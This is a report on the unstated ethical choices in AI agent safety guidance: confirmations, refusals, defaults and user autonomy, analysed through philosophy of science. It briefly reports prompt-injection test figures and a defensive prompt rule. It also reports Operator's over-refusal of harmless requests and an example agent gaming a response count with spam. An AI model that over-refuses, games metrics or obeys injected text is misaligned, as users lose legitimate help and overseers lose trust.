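# Unstated value judgements in safety checklists for AI agents

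## What safety checklists for AI agents contain

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task for someone, such as ordering a pair of running shoes. Because agents can act on people's accounts and spend their money, the companies that build them publish guidance on when an agent should stop and ask the user, what it should do without asking, and what it should refuse. Much of this guidance is clearly engineering advice, but some of it may also settle unstated ethical questions about whose interests count and how much. This report calls all such guidance "safety checklists", even when companies write it as ordinary prose.

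### An agent and the people around it

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) uses the example of buying shoes online to explain the rules for Operator, a browser-using agent released as a research preview in January 2025. The "task" is what the user wants, here a new pair of shoes, and the "actions" are the steps that lead there: searching for shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page, and completing the purchase. Operator took each step much as a person would, by looking at an image of the screen and then clicking or typing. Mistakes matter more at some steps than at others. A poor search wastes a few seconds, while an order for the wrong pair costs money or at least means the bother of a return, and OpenAI required a safeguard at the purchase step.

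An agent decides its steps as it goes. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. If the company's system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, Claude might pause and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. The shoe buyer's agent faces a similar gap in its instructions when the right size has sold out, and could try another shop, choose a similar shoe, or ask.

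Anthropic divides an agent into four parts, any of which can contain a safeguard. If an agent shops online, for example, developers can train the model to pause before paying. The harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model, might require it to flag any purchase above a hundred dollars. The tools might not include a stored payment card. The environment, meaning the product and systems where the agent runs, might limit it to two shopping sites.

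The usual names for the people involved come from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the product that uses it, which includes writing the agent's standing instructions and connecting it to tools. The user gives the agent its task. In the white paper, third parties are the other people and services the agent interacts with. More broadly, the term covers anyone else the agent's actions affect, including both the retailer and the relative whose saved card pays for the shoes.

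One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trained the model behind Operator and ran the product. If a retailer built a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model, the retailer would be a deployer, and OpenAI might share that role by running some of the infrastructure. Confusingly, OpenAI's technical documents for outside builders call the deployer a "developer".

### The seven practices of 2023

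Shavit and colleagues wrote when capable agents were still mostly a prospect. GPT-4, they noted, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They proposed seven practices:

1. Before use, the deployer or the user tests whether the agent can do the intended task reliably in the conditions it will meet.
2. The user approves any action that is too important to risk getting wrong, and the deployer or developer rules out some actions altogether.
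3. The developer gives the agent default behaviour for whatever the user leaves unsaid, such as an assumption that users would rather keep their money.
4. The deployer lets the user see the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
5. A second AI system checks the first one's reasoning and actions, since people rarely have time to read every log.
6. The agent carries an identifier, at least in high-stakes dealings, through which others can trace it to an accountable person.
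7. The user can shut the agent down at any time, and the deployer or the data-centre operator can do so if the user will not.

The purpose was to reach "agreed baseline best practices" that society could expect prudent developers, deployers and users to follow, so that after an accident people could tell who had failed to follow them. Shavit and colleagues offered the list as building blocks for that agreement, and thought the practices insufficient even for the systems of 2023. They left out methods for protecting agents from hijacking by attackers, although they expected hijacking to be a significant problem. They follow each of the seven practices with open questions, including what counts as "sufficient" testing and whether some interactions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need the user's approval. When they released the paper, OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to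 $100,000 for research on the effects of agents and on practices for making them safe.

Later guidance has the same form but answers more of the questions. OpenAI's card for Operator, published thirteen months after the white paper, describes confirmations, refusals and a supervised mode for a product that people could use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that the company carried all three over to a successor in July 2025. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) lists five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with human values and expectations, privacy, and security, which includes the hijacking that the white paper had set aside. Anthropic, too, hoped to help establish standards. Google's *Computer use* guide describes a label that builders can receive with each action a Gemini model proposes: allowed, in need of confirmation,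 or blocked. OpenAI now also addresses the question of which approvals are always necessary. It gives companies that connect its models to a browser or desktop a list of nine kinds of action, from deleting data to medical care, that need the user's confirmation every time.

The documents share a procedure, which is to break the task into actions, decide which ones could do harm, and attach a safeguard to those. This doesn't prove that the later documents derive from the white paper. The Operator card doesn't list the white paper among its references, though Agarwal and her co-author Alex Beutel contributed to both. Companies with the same problem could have arrived at the same solution separately.

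### From proceeding to refusing

Seven safeguards cover most of what agent products do with a single action. They run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Safeguard | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The agent acts without asking. | Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads the files in its working folder. |
| Log | The agent acts, and the user can check a record afterwards. | The agent enters each action in the ledger that Shavit and colleagues recommend. |
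| Rely on pre-approval | The user's original instruction already contains the permission. | Under OpenAI's guide, an agent uploads a file because the user's first message explicitly allowed it. |
| Confirm | The agent stops just before an action and asks. | OpenAI's Operator drafts an email and asks whether to send it. |
| Require supervision | The agent works only while the user is present. | On email sites, OpenAI's Operator pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. |
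| Hand off | The user performs the step personally. | OpenAI reserves the final step of a password change for the user. |
| Refuse | The agent declines. | OpenAI's Operator does not buy or sell stocks. |

Logging is attractive because it requires almost no effort from the user. Shavit and colleagues called it a lighter touch than approval, but said that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. Reversibility, meaning how easily an action's effects can be undone and by whom, appears throughout the later guidance. OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by their potential to harm the user or others and by how easily a bad outcome could be reversed.

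Users sometimes make the final choice of safeguard. In some Claude products, they can set each action to be always allowed, approved each time, or blocked, so that Claude may read a calendar freely but needs permission to send an invitation. Claude Code also has a mode in which Claude presents a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before anything happens. The user then approves several steps at once but can still intervene along the way. Anthropic's browser extension has a setting called "Automatically approve". Anthropic explains that under this setting Claude, rather than the user, reviews each action for safety and blocks any it finds unsafe, and that Claude goes back to asking the user if it keeps blocking actions.

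The same action can also fall at different points in the range. Operator asked users to confirm purchases. When Anthropic launched its browser extension in August 2025, it también listed purchasing among the high-risk actions that Claude would ask about first. A year later, Anthropic's permissions guide for the extension listed purchases among the things Claude cannot do at all, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting files, so the shoe buyer has to place the order. Both companies know that agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, but that knowledge alone does not seem to determine which rule to choose. The companies may differ in their agents' error rates, their exposure to fraud, or their view of how much risk is worth taking for convenience, but the rules don't show which.

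### Who writes the guidance, and who has to follow it

A white paper is a proposal. Staff at a developer write it for other companies, researchers and policymakers, and nobody has to follow it.

Developers publish system cards when they release products. In a system card, the developer reports on its own work, describing the risks it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The card's rules apply first to the developer's own model and product. Users encounter these rules through the product's behaviour, such as when Operator declines a bank transaction or stops to ask about an email, and most will never read the card. Developers write shorter help pages for users. On its page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists confirmations, refusals, monitoring and supervision on certain sites, and warns that these measures do not eliminate every risk.

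API guides explain to deployers how to build on a model through its application programming interface (API), the connection that lets another company's software use the model. They give deployers the work of enforcing the rules. OpenAI tells deployers to apply the confirmation rules in their own application and in the environment where the agent runs, because instructions to the model can supplement such controls but not replace them. Google likewise relies on the deployer's code to halt when an action is labelled "blocked". Developers revise these guides. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer use* guide contained the full confirmation rules. Later that year, OpenAI cut the guide's safety section to four short points and moved the rules to a second page, leaving the list of actions unchanged.

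Prompts are the most direct form of guidance because the model itself must follow them. OpenAI's guide includes passages that deployers can adapt and paste into an agent's instructions. One tells the model to complete as much of the task as it can before asking for confirmation, and to explain the risk when it asks. Another tells it never to treat text on a web page as the user's permission. Deployers can rewrite these passages, and the shoe buyer may never learn that they exist.

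### Error, attack and judgement

System cards contain evidence as well as rules. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, chiefly confirmations, reduced the risk by about 90 per cent.

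The card also has figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to obey. OpenAI assembled 31 scenarios to which an earlier version of the model had been susceptible. The model was susceptible to 62 per cent of them without mitigations, and the final version was susceptible to 23 per cent.

The samples are small and OpenAI chose them. Still, anyone deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation needs facts like these, and different facts could justify a different rule. If an agent never bought the wrong item and no web page could fool it, its user would have much less reason to want a prompt at checkout.

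The group of five errors includes both a misdated medication reminder and a wrong dish, and two people could accept OpenAI's count while disagreeing about how much trouble a user should bear to prevent each. The tests of the safeguards also leave such disagreements open. Across 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where OpenAI's policy required it, averaged over 20 categories of risky action. For ChatGPT agent the overall figure was 91 per cent, and 100 per cent for completing financial transactions. These percentages measure how closely a model keeps to the list. A model could score perfectly on a list that omitted something important or required confirmation for trivial actions. The guidance therefore depends on judgements about what matters as well as on facts about error and attack.

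## When a technical rule contains a value judgement

A normative choice is one that people who agree on all the relevant facts could still dispute, because it weighs interests or values. A dispute that more data would settle is only about facts. A checklist rule therefore contains a normative choice if two people could still reasonably disagree about it when they know everything relevant, including how often the agent errs, what harm each error does and to whom, how long a prompt takes to read, and what users say they want.

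Some rules contain almost no value judgement. "Check that a file exists before trying to open it" is good advice for anyone who wants the agent to work. A value judgement can also be uncontroversial. Nearly everyone would agree that an agent shouldn't empty a stranger's bank account to save its user a minute, but they agree because they share a view about theft, which they couldn't have reached by measuring error rates.

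Most checklist rules are partly technical and partly value judgement, so the test is more useful for finding the value judgement in a rule than for classifying the whole rule as one or the other.

### Three ordinary rules

The value judgement in the rule "log every action" is mostly about who keeps the record and for how long. Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger of the agent's actions, but they also warn that a deployer that keeps sensitive session data creates a privacy risk for the user, and that even monitoring meant only to help the user may lead people to censor themselves. If the agent reads email, its log may also contain the words of people who wrote to the user and never agreed to any logging. Two people could agree on how many extra errors a full log would catch and how likely it is to leak, yet disagree about whether to keep one. Much of this dispute would disappear if the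 log stayed on the user's own computer and the software erased it after a week.

The rule "Ask before deleting files" depends more on facts. If deleted files sit in a recycle bin for a month, a mistaken deletion takes a few clicks to undo, but if there is no backup it might destroy a month's work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ways agents fail, gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". Anyone who knows how often such mistakes happen, and whether the files can be recovered, has most of what they need to judge the rule, but they still have to weigh the occasional lost file against the bother of many prompts. The rule also assumes that keeping a file is the safe option. It usually is, but if the files are a former client's medical records, every extra day on the disk is a small risk to the client,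 and someone who puts the client's privacy first may want the deletion to go ahead.

How often an agent buys the wrong thing and how easily the user can get a refund are among the facts relevant to the rule "ask before spending money." Some people want the agent to ask only as protection against such mistakes, and would drop the rule once mistakes became rare enough. Others think that spending a person's money requires that person's consent at the time, however reliable the agent is, so no error rate would settle the disagreement. The rule also singles out money for protection. An agent following it must ask before buying a $3 bus ticket, but can take up forty other people's time with a scheduling poll without asking.

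### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem since the 1940s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that value judgements are part of scientific method itself. He thought the usual arguments for this were weak. Scientists do rely on values when they choose a problem to study, and they bring personal leanings into the laboratory. But a critic can reply that they choose the problem before the science begins, and that good scientists try to keep their leanings out of it. Rudner's own argument concerns what happens when a scientist accepts a result:

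1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, therefore, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner took his examples from quality control. People demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill someone. They accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Researchers make the same judgement when they choose a significance level, such as 5 per cent, before testing a hypothesis. The level sets how often they are willing to find an effect where none exists. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that the levels in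 common use had become established without rigid theoretical justification.

Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Neither Rudner nor Douglas was writing about AI agents, but the argument applies to them with little change. An agent about to send an email relies on a hypothesis it can't be certain of, such as that this Maria is the one the user meant. A rule about when to send and when to ask therefore sets a standard of evidence, and a standard that is good enough for a lunch invitation may be too low for a medical record. Rudner's opening premise is safer here than in science, because one can doubt whether scientists ever have to accept a hypothesis, but the agent has to either send the email or hold it back.

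Douglas examines two kinds of error. A false positive is accepting a false hypothesis, and a false negative is rejecting a true one. With a given test, a researcher can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other, and reducing both takes a better test. Rules about when an agent must ask for confirmation involve the same trade-off. For a given model, a rule that makes the agent ask more often will catch more mistakes but also interrupt more tasks that were going well. A more reliable model can reduce both problems, but until one is available, someone has to choose a balance between missed mistakes and needless interruptions.

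Douglas also argues that value judgements enter research well before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times and reported different numbers of tumours. The last time, in 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Counting every borderline case as harmless could leave the public exposed, while counting them all as cancer could impose needless costs on industry. Pathologists make these choices before a regulator sees the totals.

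Error counts for AI agents also involve a value judgement. Before OpenAI could count Operator's more serious errors, it had to decide which errors were more serious, such as the wrong dish in a food order. Readers of the system card can apply their own values to the totals, but those totals already depend on OpenAI's judgement about how to sort the errors.

Douglas sets out several limits to the argument. If the chance of error is tiny, there is little point in weighing its consequences, just as people don't plan their day around being hit by a meteorite. If an error would affect nobody outside a narrow field of research, ethical values have no bearing on the decision. Values also never count as evidence. The harm that a misdirected medical record could do is a reason to check the address more carefully, but it doesn't make the address more likely to be wrong.

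### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. He said that whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that the batch contains no active virus depends on what the vaccine is for. The same evidence might justify giving it to a pet monkey but not to a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for every use will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Reporting a probability instead lets each of them weigh the risks of their own case.

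Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is the stated figure, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his position had serious problems. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, it would be hard to follow in practice, and it didn't look much like science as people know it. Books on electrodynamics, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

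Later philosophers mostly dispute whether reporting a probability leaves the value judgements to others. Douglas points out that people treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so scientists bear some responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed as he made it, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers still have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

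Developers can partly follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing how often their agents make each kind of error and letting deployers and users choose when the agent should ask. That would be useful, but it wouldn't solve the checklist writer's problem. Jeffrey quoted the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that people really decide on actions rather than on whether to accept a hypothesis. "Ask before sending" is a decision about an action, so whoever writes that rule, like the doctor with the vaccine, can't finish the job by stating a probability. Even a settings page that leaves everything to the user needs a default, which will apply to every user who never opens the page.

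Jeffrey's example is more useful to checklist authors as a warning about broad rules. A single rule for all email covers both birthday greetings and resignation letters, and any threshold that suits one will be wrong for the other. Always choosing the strictest standard doesn't solve this because, as Jeffrey pointed out, that standard is wrong for every case that calls for a less strict one. He allowed that a scientist might instead decide separately for each use. The equivalent for an agent would be narrower rules. For example, it might ask before it emails a new contact or attaches a file, and otherwise go ahead.

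### A threshold for asking

Suppose an agent is about to email the details of a meeting, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has the date wrong. If it does, the user will lose about $5 worth of time sorting out the confusion, and the recipient will lose $100 on a non-refundable train ticket. Checking the email first would take 20 cents' worth of the user's attention. These invented figures show how a rule about when to ask depends on whose losses its author counts.

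Jeffrey describes a standard way to make such choices, which he calls the Bayes criterion. For each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the better total. Let p be the chance of an error, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the prompt always catches the error, the only cost is c. The agent should therefore ask when

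p × L > c

In practice users miss some errors even when prompted, which makes asking less valuable than the formula suggests. Leaving that aside, the meeting email gives these results:

| Whose loss counts | L | p × L | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's only | $5 | $0.05 | $0.20 | Don't ask |
| The user's and the recipient's | $105 | $1.05 | $0.20 | Ask |

Over a hundred such emails, the prompts would take $20 worth of the user's attention and prevent, on average, one error. That error would have cost the user only $5, so someone who thinks the agent works for the user and should count only the user's losses would call the prompts a waste. Someone who thinks the agent should count losses to anyone it might harm could agree with every figure in this example and still write the opposite rule.

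An author might also take a position in between, counting each dollar the recipient loses as some fraction w of a dollar the user loses. The rule should then include the prompt if 0.01 × (5 + 100w) is greater than 0.20, which happens when w is above 0.15. People who disagree about values can therefore agree on the rule. Someone who gives the recipient half the user's weight would include the prompt, as would someone who treats them equally, and only someone who sets w at 0.15 or below would leave it out.

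Adding the two losses together also involves ethical assumptions. The sum treats a dollar as equally important to both people, although a $100 ticket may be trivial to one recipient and a week's food to another. Jeffrey warned that money is only an approximate measure of value even for one person, and compared it to the mercury in a thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range. In his example, a person of moderate means who believes that the ice on a lake is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe would be wise to bet a dollar on it at even odds, but not a thousand dollars. Comparing losses between people is harder still, and some losses, such as the exposure of a secret, have no obvious price. The sum also allows a benefit to one person to make up for a harm to another. Some people would reject that and say that users shouldn't impose a serious risk on someone else to save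 themselves a moment, whatever the total.

Besides the Bayes criterion, Jeffrey discusses the minimax criterion, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Under it, people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. One simple way to apply it to the email is to compare the worst cases with and without a prompt. Without a prompt, the worst case is a $5 loss even if only the user counts, while with a prompt that always works, it is 20 cents. The agent should therefore ask under either way of counting, even if errors happened only once in a million emails.

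Jeffrey considered this far too pessimistic as a general rule. He granted that maximum caution sometimes makes sense, but admitted that he couldn't say exactly when. The question matters for agents because their developers often don't know p for a new kind of task. A rule that requires confirmation "every time" might reflect a very large estimate of the possible loss, or its author might have had no reliable estimate of the chance of error and chosen to be careful.

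### What the rule embodies and what its author intended

A rule alone doesn't show the values behind it. If a checklist lets an agent send emails without asking, its author may have neglected recipients, or may have trusted the agent to make few mistakes. An author who counted both losses in full but believed that the agent got the date wrong only once in a thousand emails would also have left out the prompt, because the expected loss would be about 10 cents, less than the cost of asking.

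A rule embodies a value if, in the conditions where agents work, following it favours some interests over others. Anyone who defends the rule must defend that result. Whether the author intended the value is a separate question about a person or a company, and answering it requires evidence such as drafts, internal discussions or public explanations. The author may have forgotten about recipients, or copied the rule from another product. Rudner drew the same distinction. He argued that any adequate account of scientific method has to include value judgements, but said that whether working scientists consciously make them at a given moment was an empirical question for the psychology and sociology of science.

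Writers on technology have long argued that designs can carry values. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner described the low bridges that Robert Moses built over parkways on Long Island. According to Winner, Moses wanted them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Winner also thought that designs could have political effects nobody had planned. He observed that many buildings and vehicles exclude disabled people through long neglect rather than active intention. Similarly, *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, describes biases in software that emerge only when people use a system in ways or conditions its designers had not planned for, or when its users are not the ones they expected.

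The sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the bridge story in 1999. He pointed out that the authorities already barred buses from the parkways, so the low bridges can't have been what kept them out. He argued more broadly that an object's political effects depend on the laws and habits around it, and that writers can too easily infer a whole social order from a single structure. This objection applies somewhat less to checklists, because they contain explicit instructions, but their effects also depend on the setting. The rule "Log every action" raises few privacy concerns on a user's own laptop but many on an employer's server.

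### Stated, implied or passed on

Authors of guidance can deal with a normative choice in four main ways.

Checklist writers can state a value judgement and give reasons for it. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone has an incentive to take precautions. They add that accountability should reduce harm as efficiently as possible. A reader who thinks accountability should depend on who is to blame, whatever the incentives, can see exactly where to disagree.

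Writers can also state a choice without giving much of a reason. Syed and colleagues rate examples of agent failure by severity. They rate an agent that sends spam to increase its count of email responses as "Critical", and a loan decision that nobody can audit as "High", one step lower. They say that these ratings are their own qualitative judgements rather than validated scores, and they list their criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could have detected the problem beforehand. They don't explain how much weight each criterion received, or why they rated the spam above the loan decision.

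Often a rule only implies a value judgement. For example, OpenAI's suggested instruction to do as much of a task as possible before asking seems to be based on the assumption that interrupting the user early is usually worse for them than having the agent waste some work. The assumption may well be right, and part of it is factual, but readers have to infer it.

The last approach is to pass the choice to someone else, as Anthropic does when it lets users set Claude's permissions for each action. This is often sensible, since users are usually the best judges of how to trade their own money against their time. But they have less claim to decide how much risk a stranger should bear for their convenience. A developer that leaves that decision to users has chosen who weighs the stranger's interests, though not how much weight those interests get. The four approaches can overlap, as when a company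 explains why it has left a choice to the user.

The 2023 white paper leaves many ethical choices open and lists them as questions. Shavit and colleagues ask how a model's measured reliability, along with other factors, should determine which actions need a person's approval. They also ask how to balance conflicting default behaviours, and how developers and deployers should divide the responsibility for instilling them. They write that AI developers cannot answer such questions alone, "nor should they". Shavit and colleagues could leave the questions open because they were not releasing a product, but a deployer that builds a shopping agent has to decide, before customers use it, whether the agent will stop at checkout and ask for approval.

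## What an agent does when the user has not said

No instruction covers everything. Shavit and colleagues point out that someone who wants help baking a cake doesn't want to tell their life story first. They won't mention their budget, how far they would travel for good vanilla, or which guest can't eat nuts, because listing it all would take longer than baking the cake and some of it hasn't occurred to them. The agent still has to choose a brand of flour. Its default is whatever it does when nobody has instructed it otherwise.

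An agent can follow an instruction exactly and still choose badly where the user has not said what they want. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "organize my files". The agent deletes what look like duplicates and moves everything else into new folders. Some users who gave that instruction would be delighted, while others would have to restore their files from backups.

An agent can resolve some uncertainty by asking the user. Shavit and colleagues suggest building agents that notice when they are unsure what the user wants and ask, especially when the answer would change what they do. But too many questions make an agent tiresome, and the answers can be sensitive. The agent also needs a standard for deciding what to ask, and a default for when the user doesn't reply. Waiting is one such default, but an agent that waits while the user is asleep will miss a discount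 that ends at midnight.

### Spend nothing, disturb nothing

Shavit and colleagues want developers to give agents common-sense background preferences, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money." In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. An agent with that background preference would have looked for a nearby shop.

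Suppose an airline cancels a woman's flight home and she asks her agent to get her on another one. The airline offers a free seat in two days, and a rival has a seat tonight for $150. The agent books the free one. She would have paid several times the price to leave tonight because her father is in hospital, which she didn't think to mention.

The default rests partly on the factual claim that most people would rather save the money, and a survey could test that claim. But even if 95 travellers in 100 would have preferred the free seat, someone would still have to decide whether saving each of them $150 justifies leaving the other five stranded. The default also suits users who are short of money better than those who are short of time.

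When the agent knows nothing about the user, Shavit and colleagues suggest a broader rule of preferring the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. This would have protected the files in Anthropic's example. It works less well for a tenant whose heating has failed and who asks her agent to get the landlord to repair it. The least disruptive step is another friendly reminder, but she has already sent three. A formal notice might get the boiler fixed, though it might also sour the relationship. The rule treats disruption as a change from the current situation, so it favours people who are content with that situation over people who want to change it.

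The two defaults can also conflict. If the shoe buyer's size sells out partway through the order, the agent has to choose between ordering the same pair from another shop for $20 more, which changes the plan least, and waiting for the first shop to restock, which costs least.

Shavit and colleagues say that users should often be able to overrule a default by asking for something specific. That helps users who know there is a default, but the stranded traveller sees a confirmation for a free seat and may never learn about the flight that left that night.

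A rule meant purely for security can have the same problem. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine an agent that may send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for one who never wants an agent to share a passport number. Changing it to suit one of them would make it worse for the other. Michael and Roesner conclude that agents need permissions that individual users can set, as well as product-wide rules.

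### Three meanings of autonomy

Anthropic promises in its framework to keep humans in control while agents work independently. A user's control, or autonomy, can mean at least three things, and a default that protects one may weaken another.

Autonomy can mean deciding each step. A man planning a work trip has this kind of autonomy if the agent shows him the hotel, the train and the restaurant, and books each only after he agrees. Autonomy can also mean having one's goals carried out. In that sense, he has more of it if he wakes up to a finished itinerary that fits his budget and his diary. Finally, it can mean being able to change the rules, for instance by telling the agent to book anything under $200 and ask about the rest.

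If an agent asks often by default, users have the most say over each step. Acting first does more for their goals, at least when the agent understands those goals, because it can keep working while they are busy. Neither default guarantees that users can change the rules.

Having the user decide every step can defeat the user's own goal. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of retirement savings. Most people are cautious about any single investment, but someone who approves each one separately and always picks the safe option will very probably retire with much less than someone who held a mix of safe and risky investments. Financial advisers therefore tend to offer clients a few ready-made packages instead of full control over every investment. The saver gives up some choices and gets more of what they were saving for, though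 someone who wanted to make those choices still loses something.

Agent products differ in which of these kinds of autonomy they offer. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to switch the requests off or approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions.

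Claude Code has had both kinds of default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded it as read-only unless the user approved other actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company replaced most approval requests with an automated check for individual subscribers and small teams. The check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action.

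| Product and mode | Who or what settles whether a step goes ahead | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat, mid-2026 | The user, for every action a permission covers | No approval in advance |
| ChatGPT agent, mid-2026 | The user, but only when OpenAI's policy calls for a question | No permissions for the remote browser |
| Claude Code, before August 2026 | The user | Can allow commands in advance or turn requests off |
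| Claude Code, auto mode | Mostly an automated check | Can return to approving each action |

ChatGPT's chat mode gave users a say over each step but little power over the rules. For example, users could not give permanent approval for calendar changes. In Claude Code, users can change the rules under either default, so Anthropic's change of default mainly affected people who had never expressed a preference. Someone who left the settings alone decided each step in July but no longer did in September.

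### When the agent refuses

A refusal limits all three kinds of autonomy. The user can't approve the step, the agent doesn't carry out the goal, and usually no setting overrides the refusal. The user can still do the task without the agent.

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it chose to have the agent refuse some lawful tasks because of their risk. These included buying or selling stocks, banking transactions, and "high-stakes decisions", which the system card doesn't define. In a test using tasks OpenAI generated, Operator refused 94 per cent of those it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI described this as a policy for an early stage, and said that it had tuned refusals in general to be especially cautious.

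That caution led Operator to refuse requests it should have accepted. OpenAI's standard refusal test includes a score for how well a model avoids this, and Operator scored 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o. However, OpenAI developed the test for ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't show how often Operator refused harmless tasks on the web. It also doesn't bear directly on stock trades, which OpenAI meant Operator to refuse.

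Protecting users from errors was a good reason for Operator to refuse bank transfers. In OpenAI's tests, Operator had trouble with random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, because it usually read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. Account numbers are similar strings. A confirmation prompt would help only if the user compared every digit, and a payment to the wrong person can be hard to recover. This reason for refusing should weaken as agents become more accurate.

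Operator's refusals only partly fit the definition of paternalism that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite. On that definition, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a person acts paternalistically when they interfere with someone's autonomy, without consent, because they believe it will benefit that person. OpenAI listed automated stock trading among regulated activities that users must not engage in without complying with the law, so protecting customers from their own choices can't have been its only concern. A developer isn't being paternalistic in Dworkin's sense when it refuses a task to avoid legal trouble or to protect someone else, though it may be too timid.

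Whether declining to help counts as interference is also debatable. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help him do it. Similarly, most Operator users could make the transfer themselves on their bank's website. But a user whose tremor makes a mouse almost unusable might want an agent for exactly that task. The charge of paternalism is strongest when a developer refuses only for the user's own good and the user has no practical way to do the task alone.

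Sometimes it may be right to limit users' choices for their own good. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an AI investment assistant so risk-seeking that it puts a client's money into lottery tickets. They ask whether a developer could responsibly offer it even to people who chose it from a menu. They compare the problem to deciding how fast a self-driving car may go, and think the acceptable limit will vary with the stakes and the kind of task.

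More recent products refuse different things, and some of their refusals are easier to get around. Unlike Operator, Anthropic's browser extension leaves purchases to the user. Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add prohibitions that hold even when an employee asks for an exception. OpenAI's current rules for outside builders require confirmation every time for some very sensitive matters, including medical care. Developers in 2026 therefore still disagree about which risks a user may accept by confirming an action.

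### Who may set the default

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single policy on confirmations into the models it used to operate computers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published in March 2026, describes a model trained instead to follow two written policies that it receives with its instructions. One is OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions, which applies across its platform. Deployers can write the other, which lets them decide when the agent should ask for confirmation of many other actions.

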